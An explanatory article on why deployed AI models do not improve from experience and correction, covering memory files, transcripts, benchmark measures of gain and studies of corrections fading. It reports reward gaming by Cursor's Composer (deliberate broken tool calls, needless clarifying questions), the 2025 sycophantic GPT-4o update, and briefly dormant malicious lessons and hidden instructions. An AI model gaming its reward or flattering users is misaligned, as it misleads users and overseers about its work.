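# Why Deployed AI Models Do Not Improve from Experience and Correction

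## What a deployed model keeps from one session to the next

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text. Because that text can include commands to other programs, companies now use these models to help with letters, analysis and software. A deployed model is one that customers are using. Its developer has finished training it, and its abilities stay roughly the same until the developer ships a new version. A person who spends a year in the same job gets better at it, partly because colleagues point out mistakes. Whether and how a deployed model can do the same is much disputed, and the answer affects how useful these systems can become.

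Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to draft a letter to a supplier. The draft gives the delivery date as 10/12/2026, meaning 12 October. The user replies that the company writes dates day-first, and the assistant apologises and changes the date to 12/10/2026. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation and asks for a reminder to the same supplier. The assistant writes the date as 10/12/2026 again, so a supplier who reads it day-first will deliver in December.

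The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made this kind of complaint prominent in June 2025 with his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He wrote that a model picks up his taste while he drafts a text with it, but that this understanding "is lost by the end of the session".

### Where a correction can go

The assistant's general knowledge of dates, such as that both orders exist, comes from its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the responses become useful, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, explains. This adjustment stops at release, so a user who tells the model in a chat that it did well or badly does not change the weights.

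The assistant's knowledge of this company on Monday came from its context, the text a model can see while it answers. Developers measure the context's maximum length, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or about a dozen novels. Once the user sent the remark about dates, it was in the context, so the assistant could follow it for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which text in the context changes the model's behaviour but not its weights.

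A model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else, including assembling the context, running the tools the model calls, and storing files and notes. The ChatGPT application is a harness, and so is Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding work. The harness also determines when a session begins. A session is one continuous conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools), and each new session starts with a fresh context. Whatever the harness keeps between sessions, such as notes, rules, skills or old transcripts, is its persistent state.

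The corrected letter does carry over to the next session, because it is saved in the company's files. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of agents on sequences of professional tasks, counts application records of this kind as part of the environment, not the agent. On Tuesday the assistant can still pick up the date format from Monday's letter if it happens to open that letter.

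The same paper has a compact rule for how a system changes with experience:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, s for the persistent state and e for the experience, which in this case is the wrong date, the user's remark and the corrected draft. U is the procedure that turns the experience into changes. It takes all three and returns the weights and state the system has after the episode. The rule covers a system that retrains itself every night as well as one that only makes notes.

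For a deployed model, the rule reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′). The weights θ stay the same, and only the state s can change. A correction made on Monday can affect Tuesday's session only if the harness records something in s on Monday and puts it into the context on Tuesday, because the model has no other access to it.

### Tuesday under three set-ups

**No storage.** Programmers who call a model directly start with no storage. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless, meaning that the caller resends the whole conversation with each new message. So even on Monday, the assistant followed the correction only because the harness kept resending the user's remark. Anthropic is testing a variant that holds the conversation on its own servers, but a thread there expires five minutes after the last request. If the harness discards the text on Monday evening, s′ equals s, and on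 Tuesday the model cannot see the correction, though the company's logs may still have a copy. Consumers can choose something similar by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT. It creates no memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, but it can read existing ones if the user allows that.

The assistant then writes the date in whichever order its weights and the rest of Tuesday's context make likely, which may happen to be the right one. If the user pastes in an email from the supplier full of day-first dates, the assistant may well use that order too.

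Monday's chat could still influence the weights of a later version of the model. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has the setting for this switched on, though the remark would be only one line in an enormous amount of text. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business workspaces, so a remark made there would normally not influence later versions.

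Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways Claude Code can keep a note between sessions. The user can add a line to an instruction file, a text file in the project that loads at the start of every session. This file is usually named CLAUDE.md, though Claude Code can now also read AGENTS.md, the name other coding agents use. The model can also write notes itself through auto memory, which is on by default and draws on the user's corrections and preferences. Either way, Tuesday's session can start with a line such as "Write dates day-first, for example 12/10/2026" already in the context. The rest of Monday's conversation is gone, so if the user also mentioned that American customers should get the month first, that exception survives only if the user or the model wrote it down too.

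A note about the date format may be missing from a later session. The model saves only what it judges will be useful later, and it may not save a date format. Auto memory belongs to one code repository and is stored on the user's machine, so the note won't load when the user drafts a letter from another project or when a colleague uses the assistant. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory load at the start of a session. Even when the note loads, the assistant can still get the date wrong. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats these files as context, not enforced configuration, and that anyone who wants to block an action outright should use a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs whatever the model decides.

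Anthropic advises adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when you type a correction you already typed last session. A user who follows that advice writes the rule down on Tuesday, after the reminder has gone wrong.

ChatGPT similarly stores saved memories apart from chats, so deleting a chat leaves any memory saved from it in place. ChatGPT can also draw on old chats, but OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says that it does not remember every detail of them and recommends a saved memory for anything it should always keep in mind.

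Notes can considerably improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), agents served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After a failed conversation, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a single rule from it, in the form "when this situation, then this action". In the letters example, the rule would be "when writing a date for this company, then put the day first". Over four rounds of the same 97 tasks, Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 2.6 times as often with the notes as without them. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. These conditions were favorable, because the feedback was always right and the tasks repeated unchanged. All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

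**The full transcript.** The harness can also keep the whole session. Claude Code saves each session to a transcript file as it runs. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, resuming a session restores the messages, the tool calls and their results, and usually the same model. Strictly speaking, a user who does this on Tuesday is continuing Monday's session. Nobody had to decide on Monday what would matter later, because the user's own words are in the context again, along with the wrong date and the corrected one.

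The context window limits what a resumed session can restore. When a long session gets close to the limit, Claude Code compacts it, replacing older messages with a summary. A session resumed after that loads the summary, the messages that the last compaction left alone and everything since, but not the summarised messages. If the remark about dates came early in a long Monday session, it stays in context only if the summary mentions it. A rule in the project's main instruction file is safer, since that file loads again after compaction.

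Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation when they switch to unrelated work, because old text takes up room needed for relevant files and uses tokens on every message. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in long-running agents, where growing unmanaged context dilutes the relevant signals and slows responses. Users therefore have good reason to start a new conversation for an unrelated task, but the new conversation won't include any corrections they made in the old one.

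### Why developers freeze the weights

If θ could change, the user would need none of this. A round of training on Monday evening could make day-first dates the assistant's default. Sean Goedecke points out in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that the mechanics are no obstacle, since a developer could keep running new user input through its existing training process. The hard part, he says, is making the model better rather than worse. People have to supervise training closely, and the result depends heavily on luck.

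Training a model on new material can make it worse by overwriting what it learned before. Research on small neural networks showed this in 1989, and it still happens in large models. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, and it occurs because old and new abilities share the same weights. IBM groups the remedies into three kinds: revisiting old data during the new training, limiting how far important weights may shift, and adding capacity for the new skill. These reduce the forgetting but do not eliminate it. It is also unclear whether training on a company's own material would teach a model much about the company. Goedecke says that training a model on a code repository does not give it knowledge of how the repository works, though he bases this on general experience and one forum thread.

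The same weights serve many customers. If Monday's correction changed them, the assistant would start to write day-first dates for a firm in Chicago too, so each customer would need its own version. Storage need not be the main expense. A technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, which takes up about as much memory as one short phone video, by Transformer's comparison, but suits only small changes. Updating each version is a larger burden. Tablan and colleagues list training infrastructure, the risk of forgetting, and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, which they consider prohibitive for many organisations. Goedecke thinks a laboratory could hardly keep its models safe if many customers each trained their own.

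More money would help less with testing than with the other difficulties. A developer tests a model before release, and the results apply to the weights it tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that if a model goes on learning after deployment, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said customers trust that what worked yesterday will work today, but a model that learns continuously could behave differently for different users.

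Some of those users would also try to corrupt it. Today, an attacker who hides instructions in a document needs the model reading it to have access to something valuable at that moment. Goedecke worries that a malicious lesson in the weights could stay inactive until the model gets such access, for instance to payments. A false note saved to a file can also do harm in later sessions, but a user can read the file and delete the note.

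Notes also move more easily to a new model. Lessons that a customer has trained into one model's weights may be lost when the developer releases the next, and Goedecke expects customers would put off upgrading for that reason. In the banking experiment, each model did better with the notes the other had written than with none, by 22.4 percentage points for Mistral Large and 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 5.

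Researchers are still working on models whose weights change after release. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of them itself, and its best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody had replicated the result when the article appeared. Each session in the experiment started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate across sessions.

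## What counts as improving from experience

Suppose the assistant writes the supplier's date day-first on Tuesday. It may have learned from Monday's correction, as the user will probably conclude. But it could also have copied the format from an email the user pasted in, or the developer could have released a new model version overnight. Or the assistant may have got the date wrong again in its first draft and fixed it only after the user complained a second time.

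A system improves from experience if it does a later task better than the same system would have done it without the earlier experience. "System" here means the model together with its harness and persistent state, since a user deals with all of them at once. The definition compares a Tuesday that follows Monday's session with a Tuesday that doesn't. By this definition, neither the pasted email nor the new version shows improvement from experience. With the email pasted in, the assistant would have gotten the date right on either Tuesday, because it could already follow a pattern in its context. The new version would have gotten the date right even for a user who had never corrected anything.

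The second complaint made Tuesday's letter better, but it counts as improvement from experience only if it also makes the next letter better. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a store of corrected mistakes for agents, separates these two effects by freezing the store after the agent has collected corrections on one set of tasks. On a new set, the agent may still use feedback to revise its answer within a task, but it cannot save anything for the next one. Because these revisions also raise the final score, one must compare it with the score of an agent without the store to see what the earlier corrections contributed.

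Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn2Play Bench* that an agent that gets better at a familiar task may only have recovered something from its original training. For example, an agent might use the wrong variant of a database language, see an error message and use the right one from then on. This still counts as improvement, because the agent would have repeated the error without the first attempt. But it is weak evidence that the agent could learn something no training text contains, such as how one company organises its files. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote games with rules no model could have read about, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted.

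### Gain

A teacher cannot compare a pupil who took a course with the same pupil who didn't. With a model, researchers can come close, because they can start the same system twice. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give a system a series of related tasks in two ways. In the stateful run, the system has its earlier tasks available, either in its context or in a memory store. In the stateless run, it does every task with none of that. The gain on task t is the difference between the two scores:

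gain(t) = stateful score(t) − stateless score(t)

Subtracting the stateless score largely removes the effect of a task's difficulty for the system, because that difficulty affects both scores. Suppose a system scores 0.50 on the first task of a series and 0.70 on the tenth. If the stateless run also rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the tasks got easier and the gain is zero. If the tasks get harder instead, a system may stay at 0.60 throughout while its stateless run drops to 0.40, which is a gain of 0.20 even though the system's score is flat. Something like this happened in the database task of Continual Learning Bench, where the stateless scores often fell to zero and the stateful ones did not.

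A system that scores 0.90 on every task, with or without its history, has not improved from experience, however useful it is. This result doesn't show whether the system can improve, because the tasks may have left it almost nothing to learn, or it may have failed to learn what was there to learn. Asawa and colleagues therefore accept a task only if every system starts well below the maximum score and the missing knowledge is specific to the task.

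Experience can also make a strong system worse. *REM* (2026) gave the same stored experience to five coding models. The three that solved at most 31.3% of the tasks without it gained between 1.0 and 4.1 percentage points. The two that solved more than 47% without it did worse when they had it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The paper's explanation is that the stored material displaced the reasoning of a model that would have found the bug by itself. Each model had only one run, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

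### Normalized gain

A system that already scores 0.90 cannot gain more than 0.10 if the maximum is 1, while one that scores 0.40 can gain 0.60. Asawa and colleagues call this remaining distance the headroom and divide by it:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Here each score is an average over the series. The idea comes from education research, and the paper cites Richard Hake's 1998 survey of mechanics tests taken by six thousand physics students. Two invented systems, each with a maximum score of 1, illustrate the idea.

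| | Stateless | Stateful | Gain | Headroom | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 25% |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.30 | about 17% |

System B scores higher than System A but learns less. A customer with one job should choose B, because it does better without practice than A does with it. A might overtake B in a longer series, but only if it kept improving, and we can't tell whether it would from an average over this series.

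Real systems also rank differently by score and by gain. Asawa and colleagues gave several models a notepad and scored them on a scale where zero is GPT-5.4's performance without any history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% with a normalized gain of 18.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 8.0% with a gain of 7.8%. The difference in score is within the margin of error, but the difference in gain exceeds it.

Dividing by headroom can change which system ranks higher. If A went from 0.40 to 0.52 and B from 0.70 to 0.77, A would have the larger gain (0.12 against 0.07) but B would have the larger normalized gain (23% against 20%). The division gives a point more weight the closer a system already is to the maximum. This choice is reasonable if the last mistakes are the hardest to eliminate. The division also magnifies chance variation. A system that moves from 0.95 to 0.97 has gained 40% of its headroom, but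 if the second score had been 0.93 by chance, the figure would be minus 40%.

Normalized gain also depends on the chosen maximum. For the coding task in Continual Learning Bench, the maximum corresponds to fixing every bug in a single step, which is hardly possible for an agent that first has to look at the code. The true headroom is therefore smaller than the value used in the formula, so the normalized gain comes out too low.

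The stateless run should be measured as carefully as the stateful one. Asawa and colleagues ran most of their stateful systems five times, varying the task order where the task allowed it, but ran each stateless baseline only once. They report the same error margins for the gains in each task as for the scores, so the margins on the gains leave out any random variation in the baseline.

### Remembering without using, and using without remembering

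An assistant can recall every past session word for word without improving from experience. If a user has told it not to put the month first in dates, it may quote that instruction exactly when asked, then write a reminder with the month first. It would still do very well on tests that grade a memory system by asking questions about old conversations.

*Leto* (2026) argues that a memory should be judged by its effect on the outcome of a request, not by how faithfully it represents the past. A memory's gain for a single request is the difference between the outcome when the agent receives the memory and the outcome when it receives none. Each outcome is a success or a failure, so a memory can turn a failure into a success, turn a success into a failure, or make no difference. A correct, relevant note may be worthless because the agent ignores it or would have got the answer anyway.

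The gap between recalling a fact and using it is large enough to measure. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) tests memory systems for long conversations with a fictional character. It pairs direct questions about a fact with situations in which the fact should affect the reply. Even the memory system with the smallest gap had a success rate 20.1 percentage points lower in the situations than on the questions. In a sample of audited failures, the model never received the fact in 36 cases, and in 64 it received the fact but didn't use it.

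One agent in Continual Learning Bench failed in the second way. It went through 20 studies of an invented disease, estimating survival for 36 groups of patients in each. In the fifteenth study, the data lacked the variables that define 28 of these groups. The agent's notepad contained relevant material from earlier studies, but the agent treated the groups as part of some other study's scheme and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored 0.005, where the maximum averages 0.162. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a related danger, that an agent may use a record but apply an old strategy under conditions where it no longer holds.

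*Transformer* compares current models to Leonard, the main character of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. It holds that learning, at its core, means updating a model's weights, so a model that relies on stored notes can't really learn from its mistakes.

By the definition above, Leonard improves if his notes lead him to act better than he would have without them. The disagreement is partly about whether the notebook counts as part of the system, since Leonard may be better with it even if he is no better on his own. A user who wants a correct letter cares how well the model and its notes work together, and the banking agents of the last section met the definition even though their weights were frozen. The stricter view still matters to a developer, who needs to know whether a lesson is in the notes or in the weights.

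### Products that learn from all their users

Some developers often update a model's weights based on how people use it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. The training uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

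The post gives a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can compute the next one. In September 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

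Cursor has since done something similar with Composer, its model for larger coding jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result against its tests and can ship a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, which gave the old and new models to different users over the same period, the new model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

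The A/B test applies the gain comparison to a whole product. Both groups of users bring the same mix of easy and hard work, so the difference in their results comes from the extra training. On this evidence, Composer as a product improves from experience, though the figures are small and come from Cursor itself.

Even if an assistant improves overall, one user's corrections may barely change how it treats her. Suppose a programmer rejects a suggestion because her team avoids a certain library. The rejection enters training as a number, without the reason. It slightly changes the weights that all customers share, and if programmers elsewhere keep accepting that library, the average moves the other way. One can apply the definition to her alone by removing her sessions and training again. The next version would almost certainly treat her the same. She benefits from the corrections of thousands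 of other users, but her own has almost no effect unless the harness saves it. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for specific organisations, which would give each correction more influence.

Improvement also has to be judged by a measure that training hasn't already distorted. Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor found both behaviors and changed the reward, but either would have looked like improvement if judged by the reward alone.

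OpenAI ran into a larger version of this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

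Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. If ratings did have the effect OpenAI suspects, the product learned from its users, but it learned to please them. A user who had spent weeks telling ChatGPT to stop agreeing with everything would have found it worse at following that correction.

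### Old lessons and new ones

A single figure for gain combines two abilities, stability and plasticity, and an assistant can have one without the other. Suppose the user moves to the company's American office, where the house style for letters is the same but dates put the month first. An assistant with good stability keeps what still holds, so its first American letter already follows the house style. If it also has good plasticity, it picks up what is new and gets the dates right by the second or third letter. With good stability but poor plasticity, it would keep putting the day first for a long time.

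Asawa and colleagues split the normalized gain into stability and plasticity. Their series contain stretches of similar tasks, and the conditions change from one stretch to the next. The gain on the first task of each stretch counts towards stability, because the system has had no feedback yet on the new conditions. The gain on all other tasks counts towards plasticity. They divide both parts by the same headroom and weight each by its share of the tasks, so the two add up to the total normalized gain.

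System A from the table can serve as an example. Say it does ten tasks in two stretches of five, with a stateless score of 0.40 on each. On task 1 it has no history, so its gain is zero. On task 6, the first after the switch, it misapplies an old lesson and scores 0.30, a gain of −0.10. On the other eight tasks it gains 0.20 each. The average gain on tasks 1 and 6 is −0.05, and they make up a fifth of the series:

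stability: 0.2 × (−0.05) / 0.60 ≈ −1.7%

plasticity: 0.8 × 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 26.7%

The sum is the 25% from before. System A adapts well and carries lessons across the switch badly, which the total alone doesn't reveal.

The stability figure is based on very little evidence, since only task 6 could show whether lessons carried over. The split between stability and plasticity also depends on a task's position in the series, regardless of what went wrong. The agent that ignored its notes at the fifteenth study failed to use old lessons, but because that study was the third in its stretch, the failure lowers its plasticity score.

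### Learning slopes

Learning is most familiarly pictured as a curve that rises with practice. Li and colleagues fit a straight line through the scores of successive attempts at a game and call its steepness the learning slope. They also report a learning gain, which is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few. Unlike the gain above, it compares late attempts with early ones rather than scores with and without experience. In their results, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score and improved by 5.2 points per attempt. Qwen 3.8 Max scored about ten points lower on average but improved by 6.3 points per attempt.

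A fast learner can have a lower slope than a slow one. Suppose one player scores 40, 80, 80, 80 and 80 over five attempts, and another scores 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The first reaches 80 on its second attempt and has a slope of 8, while the second doesn't reach 80 until its fifth and has a slope of 10. Learning gain also ranks the second player higher, at 30 against 20. A system that begins close to the maximum also has a low slope, because it has little room to improve.

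Scores can also rise or fall across attempts without any learning. Li and colleagues included agents that keep no memory between attempts, so their slopes should be zero. The slope for these agents was −1.08 points per attempt with Claude Opus 5 and +0.42 with Kimi K3. A slope of one point per attempt may therefore come from noise or from later versions of a game being harder or easier. Some apparent rule learning is also memorization of one layout. When the researchers changed the layout between attempts but kept the rules, the slope fell for seven of nine agents.

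Subtracting the forgetful agent's slope solves part of the problem, just as gain is calculated by subtracting the stateless score. Kimi K3 had a slope of 4.69 with full records of its earlier attempts, and the subtraction leaves about 4.3 points per attempt that came from those records.

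## Errors that survive a correction in the same conversation

A correction can fail even within the conversation where the user made it. An assistant told that dates are written day first may still get the next date wrong, even though the user's remark is in its context.

Suppose Monday's conversation goes on longer. After the remark about dates, the assistant replies "You're right, sorry about that" and changes the delivery date from 10/12/2026 to 12/10/2026. The user then asks for a friendlier opening, and after that for a sentence on where the driver can park. The assistant sends back the whole letter with the new sentence, but the delivery date is 10/12/2026 again.

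A correction can achieve four things: acknowledgement, where the model admits the mistake; application, where it fixes the answer the user objected to; persistence, where it keeps to the correction in later turns; and extension, where it also follows the correction in similar cases the user didn't mention. This correction achieved only the first two. If the letter had asked for payment by 11/05/2026, meaning 5 November, an assistant that extended the correction would have changed that date too.

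Uptake is how much a correction changes what the model does afterwards, as opposed to what it says about the correction. An apology alone therefore involves no uptake, though a user may well take it as a sign that the problem is solved. If a user asks for a date to be written day first, the model might fix it without comment, or apologise and send the same date again. It might also apply the correction too widely, for instance by switching the dates in a letter to an American customer.

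### Questioning an answer

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), computational linguists at Bielefeld University, tested on a large scale whether models apply corrections. Their paper, *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, is about repair, conversation analysts' term for the ways speakers sort out trouble in a conversation. They gave five models 2,511 maths word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. One of the unanswerable problems has −6 crayons in each row, and the right response is to say that it can't be solved.

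The researchers then challenged every answer in three separate versions of the conversation. In one they asked "Are you sure?", in another they asked whether the model was sure its specific answer was correct, and in the third they suggested a different answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?". They picked 36 because it is not the right answer to any of the answerable problems.

On the first attempt, the models solved between 85% (Mistral 7B) and 98% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the answerable problems. On the unanswerable ones, the best model, Phi-4, responded correctly only 45% of the time. The table shows what four of the models did with their wrong answers after a challenge. The ranges cover the three kinds of challenge, and the remaining replies contained a new wrong answer.

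| Model | Answerable: old error kept | Answerable: right answer | Unanswerable: old error kept | Unanswerable: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72–73% | about 5–10% | 73–77% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 75–82% | about 5–10% | 77–92% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57–59% | 12–24% | 43–48% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | at most 38% | 62–70% | 44–51% | 45–52% |

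GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly repeated their errors, while the DeepSeek model fixed more than half of its errors on answerable problems. GPT-4o's persistence has a benefit, since it also kept over 99% of its correct answers to answerable problems when challenged.

How Mistral 7B, the fifth model, responded depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up. When the researchers repeated its wrong answer to an answerable problem and asked if it was sure, it gave the right answer 62.1% of the time. When they suggested 36, it gave a new wrong answer 78.9% of the time. The suggestion of 36 had a similar effect on Claude for the unanswerable problems, where only 13% of its wrong answers turned into right ones and 38.6% turned into new errors.

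The figures for answerable problems are based on few wrong answers. Claude got 98% of these problems right, which left about 50 wrong answers, so each one counts for about two percentage points. GPT-4o gave about 75 wrong answers. The figures for unanswerable problems are more reliable because each model gave more than 1,400 wrong answers.

These challenges are also weaker than most corrections. None of the three includes the right answer or an outright statement that the model is wrong, whereas the user who corrected the delivery date gave both. The study therefore probably understates how often a model fixes an error after a clear correction.

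The models' first answers, before any challenge, suggest that a model often mentions a difficulty and then answers as if it weren't there. When Claude gave a number for an unanswerable problem, it also pointed out the defect in 69.7% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 60.4% and Phi-4 in 42.2%. These rates are approximate because they come from a simple classifier with an accuracy of 75%.

### Corrections that fade

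Yan, Luo and Zhang (2024), in *RefuteBench*, found that as a conversation got longer, models gradually forgot the user's feedback and went back to their own answers. Their *RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) measured this loss step by step. Six models translated sentences from English into Chinese, summarised news reports and wrote articles. One of the six, Llama 3.1 70B, also played a dissatisfied user who asked every model for changes in wording or style. OpenAI's o1-mini graded how well each reply followed the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its grades correlated at 0.79 with those of human graders, whose grades correlated at 0.84 with each other.

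The models usually applied a request well at first, with an average grade above 4.5 in most combinations of model and task. The researchers then graded how well the text still followed the user's first request after two more requests, and all six models' grades had fallen on all three tasks. GPT-4o's translations fell from 4.76 to 4.32, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.83 to 3.90, and Llama 3.1 70B's summaries from 4.96 to 3.51. The same thing happened to the delivery date when the user asked for a friendlier opening and a sentence about parking.

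In another version, the user made one request, asked three unrelated questions and then gave the original task again. The corrected text was still in the context, so the model only had to reproduce it. GPT-4o's summary score still fell from 4.77 to 3.53. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translation score hardly changed (4.83 to 4.71), but its summary and article scores each fell by about 0.6 points.

The requests themselves may have caused some of this slippage. The researchers instructed the simulated user to be vague, abstract and emotional. It was not supposed to contradict its earlier requests, but a text can satisfy only so many such demands at once. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised a 171-word football report in 120 words. After the user's requests, the summary was 202 words long and opened with an eerie silence over the training ground. A human editor might have struggled with this user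 too. A date format is easier to keep to, because it doesn't conflict with anything else in the letter. The six models are also at least about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how far current models would slip.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

A conversation can go wrong even if the user never corrects anything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered three hours has to discard that answer and work out that Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.

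The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six kinds, including code, database queries and summaries. They ran each instruction ten times per model and set-up, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction arrived in pieces, and scores were on average 39% lower than with the full instruction. Splitting the instruction accounted for little of this drop, because the models reached 95.1% of their full-instruction score when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list.

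Laban and colleagues split the drop into aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the score a model reaches in its best runs of an instruction, measured at the 90th percentile. Unreliability is the distance between the best and the worst runs:

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the instruction was given in pieces, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. So the models could often still do the task, but success in a given conversation depended largely on luck. The researchers observed that models tended to answer too early, based on assumptions, and then relied on those answers.

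The effect persists in 2026 models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with 627 instructions and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with the full instruction but not the smallest loss, so a model's performance on complete instructions does not reliably predict how well it performs in a conversation.

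These losses look much smaller than 39% partly because that figure is relative to each model's own starting score. GPT-4o took part in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison. Averaged over the six kinds of task, it lost about 28 points out of 100 in the 2025 results and 19 in the rerun. The rerun's conditions were evidently milder, so newer models look better than they would have in 2025. Within the rerun, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, fewer than GPT-4o, so there has been some progress, though DeepSeek V3.2 lost more than GPT-4o.

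*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to question answering. The drop occurs when a model answers from memory and remains when it can search documents, although searching improves the answers overall.

### Changed and rejected requirements

Laban and colleagues' simulated user adds details but never takes one back. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, added changes of mind to 414 of the same tasks. In one of them, a chef buys four bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the total of $300. The user mentions the four bags early on. In the basic version, the user simply goes on to the weight and the price. In the other three versions, one of the following happens first:

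- The user asks two harmless questions about the number of bags.
- The user suggests two bags instead and then confirms the change.
- The user suggests two bags instead and then drops the idea.

The user then supplies the remaining details, and the researchers grade only the final answer. The correct answer is $150 if the user confirmed the change and $300 otherwise.

A confirmed change resembles a correction because the model has to replace something it was working with, although nobody has made a mistake. More messages follow the change, so the model has to both apply it and keep applying it to get the final answer right. A wrong answer could mean that the model never applied the change or that it later stopped applying it.

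The averages over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are as follows.

| How the user presents the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with two harmless questions | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change the user confirms | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change the user rejects | 47.4% |

Most of the loss, 36.3 percentage points, comes from splitting the task. Compared with the plain split version, the models lose another 5.55 points when the user confirms a change and 8.06 when the user rejects one. Harmless questions alone account for 4.43 of those points, so the change itself accounts for only about 1.1 points if confirmed and 3.6 if rejected. The changed tasks weren't harder, since the models solved 90.9% of them when given them directly in one message.

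Changes of mind also lowered accuracy without a long conversation. Compared with a message that stated only the final task, a single message containing the original task, a suggested change and the user's decision lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the user confirmed the change and 7.5 points when the user rejected it.

Chen and colleagues then looked at ten models and the tasks each had solved when the conversation contained no change of mind but failed when it contained one. After a rejected change there were 748 such errors, and 446 of them (59.6%) contained the content the user had rejected. After a confirmed change there were 649, and 201 (31.0%) contained the requirement the user had replaced.

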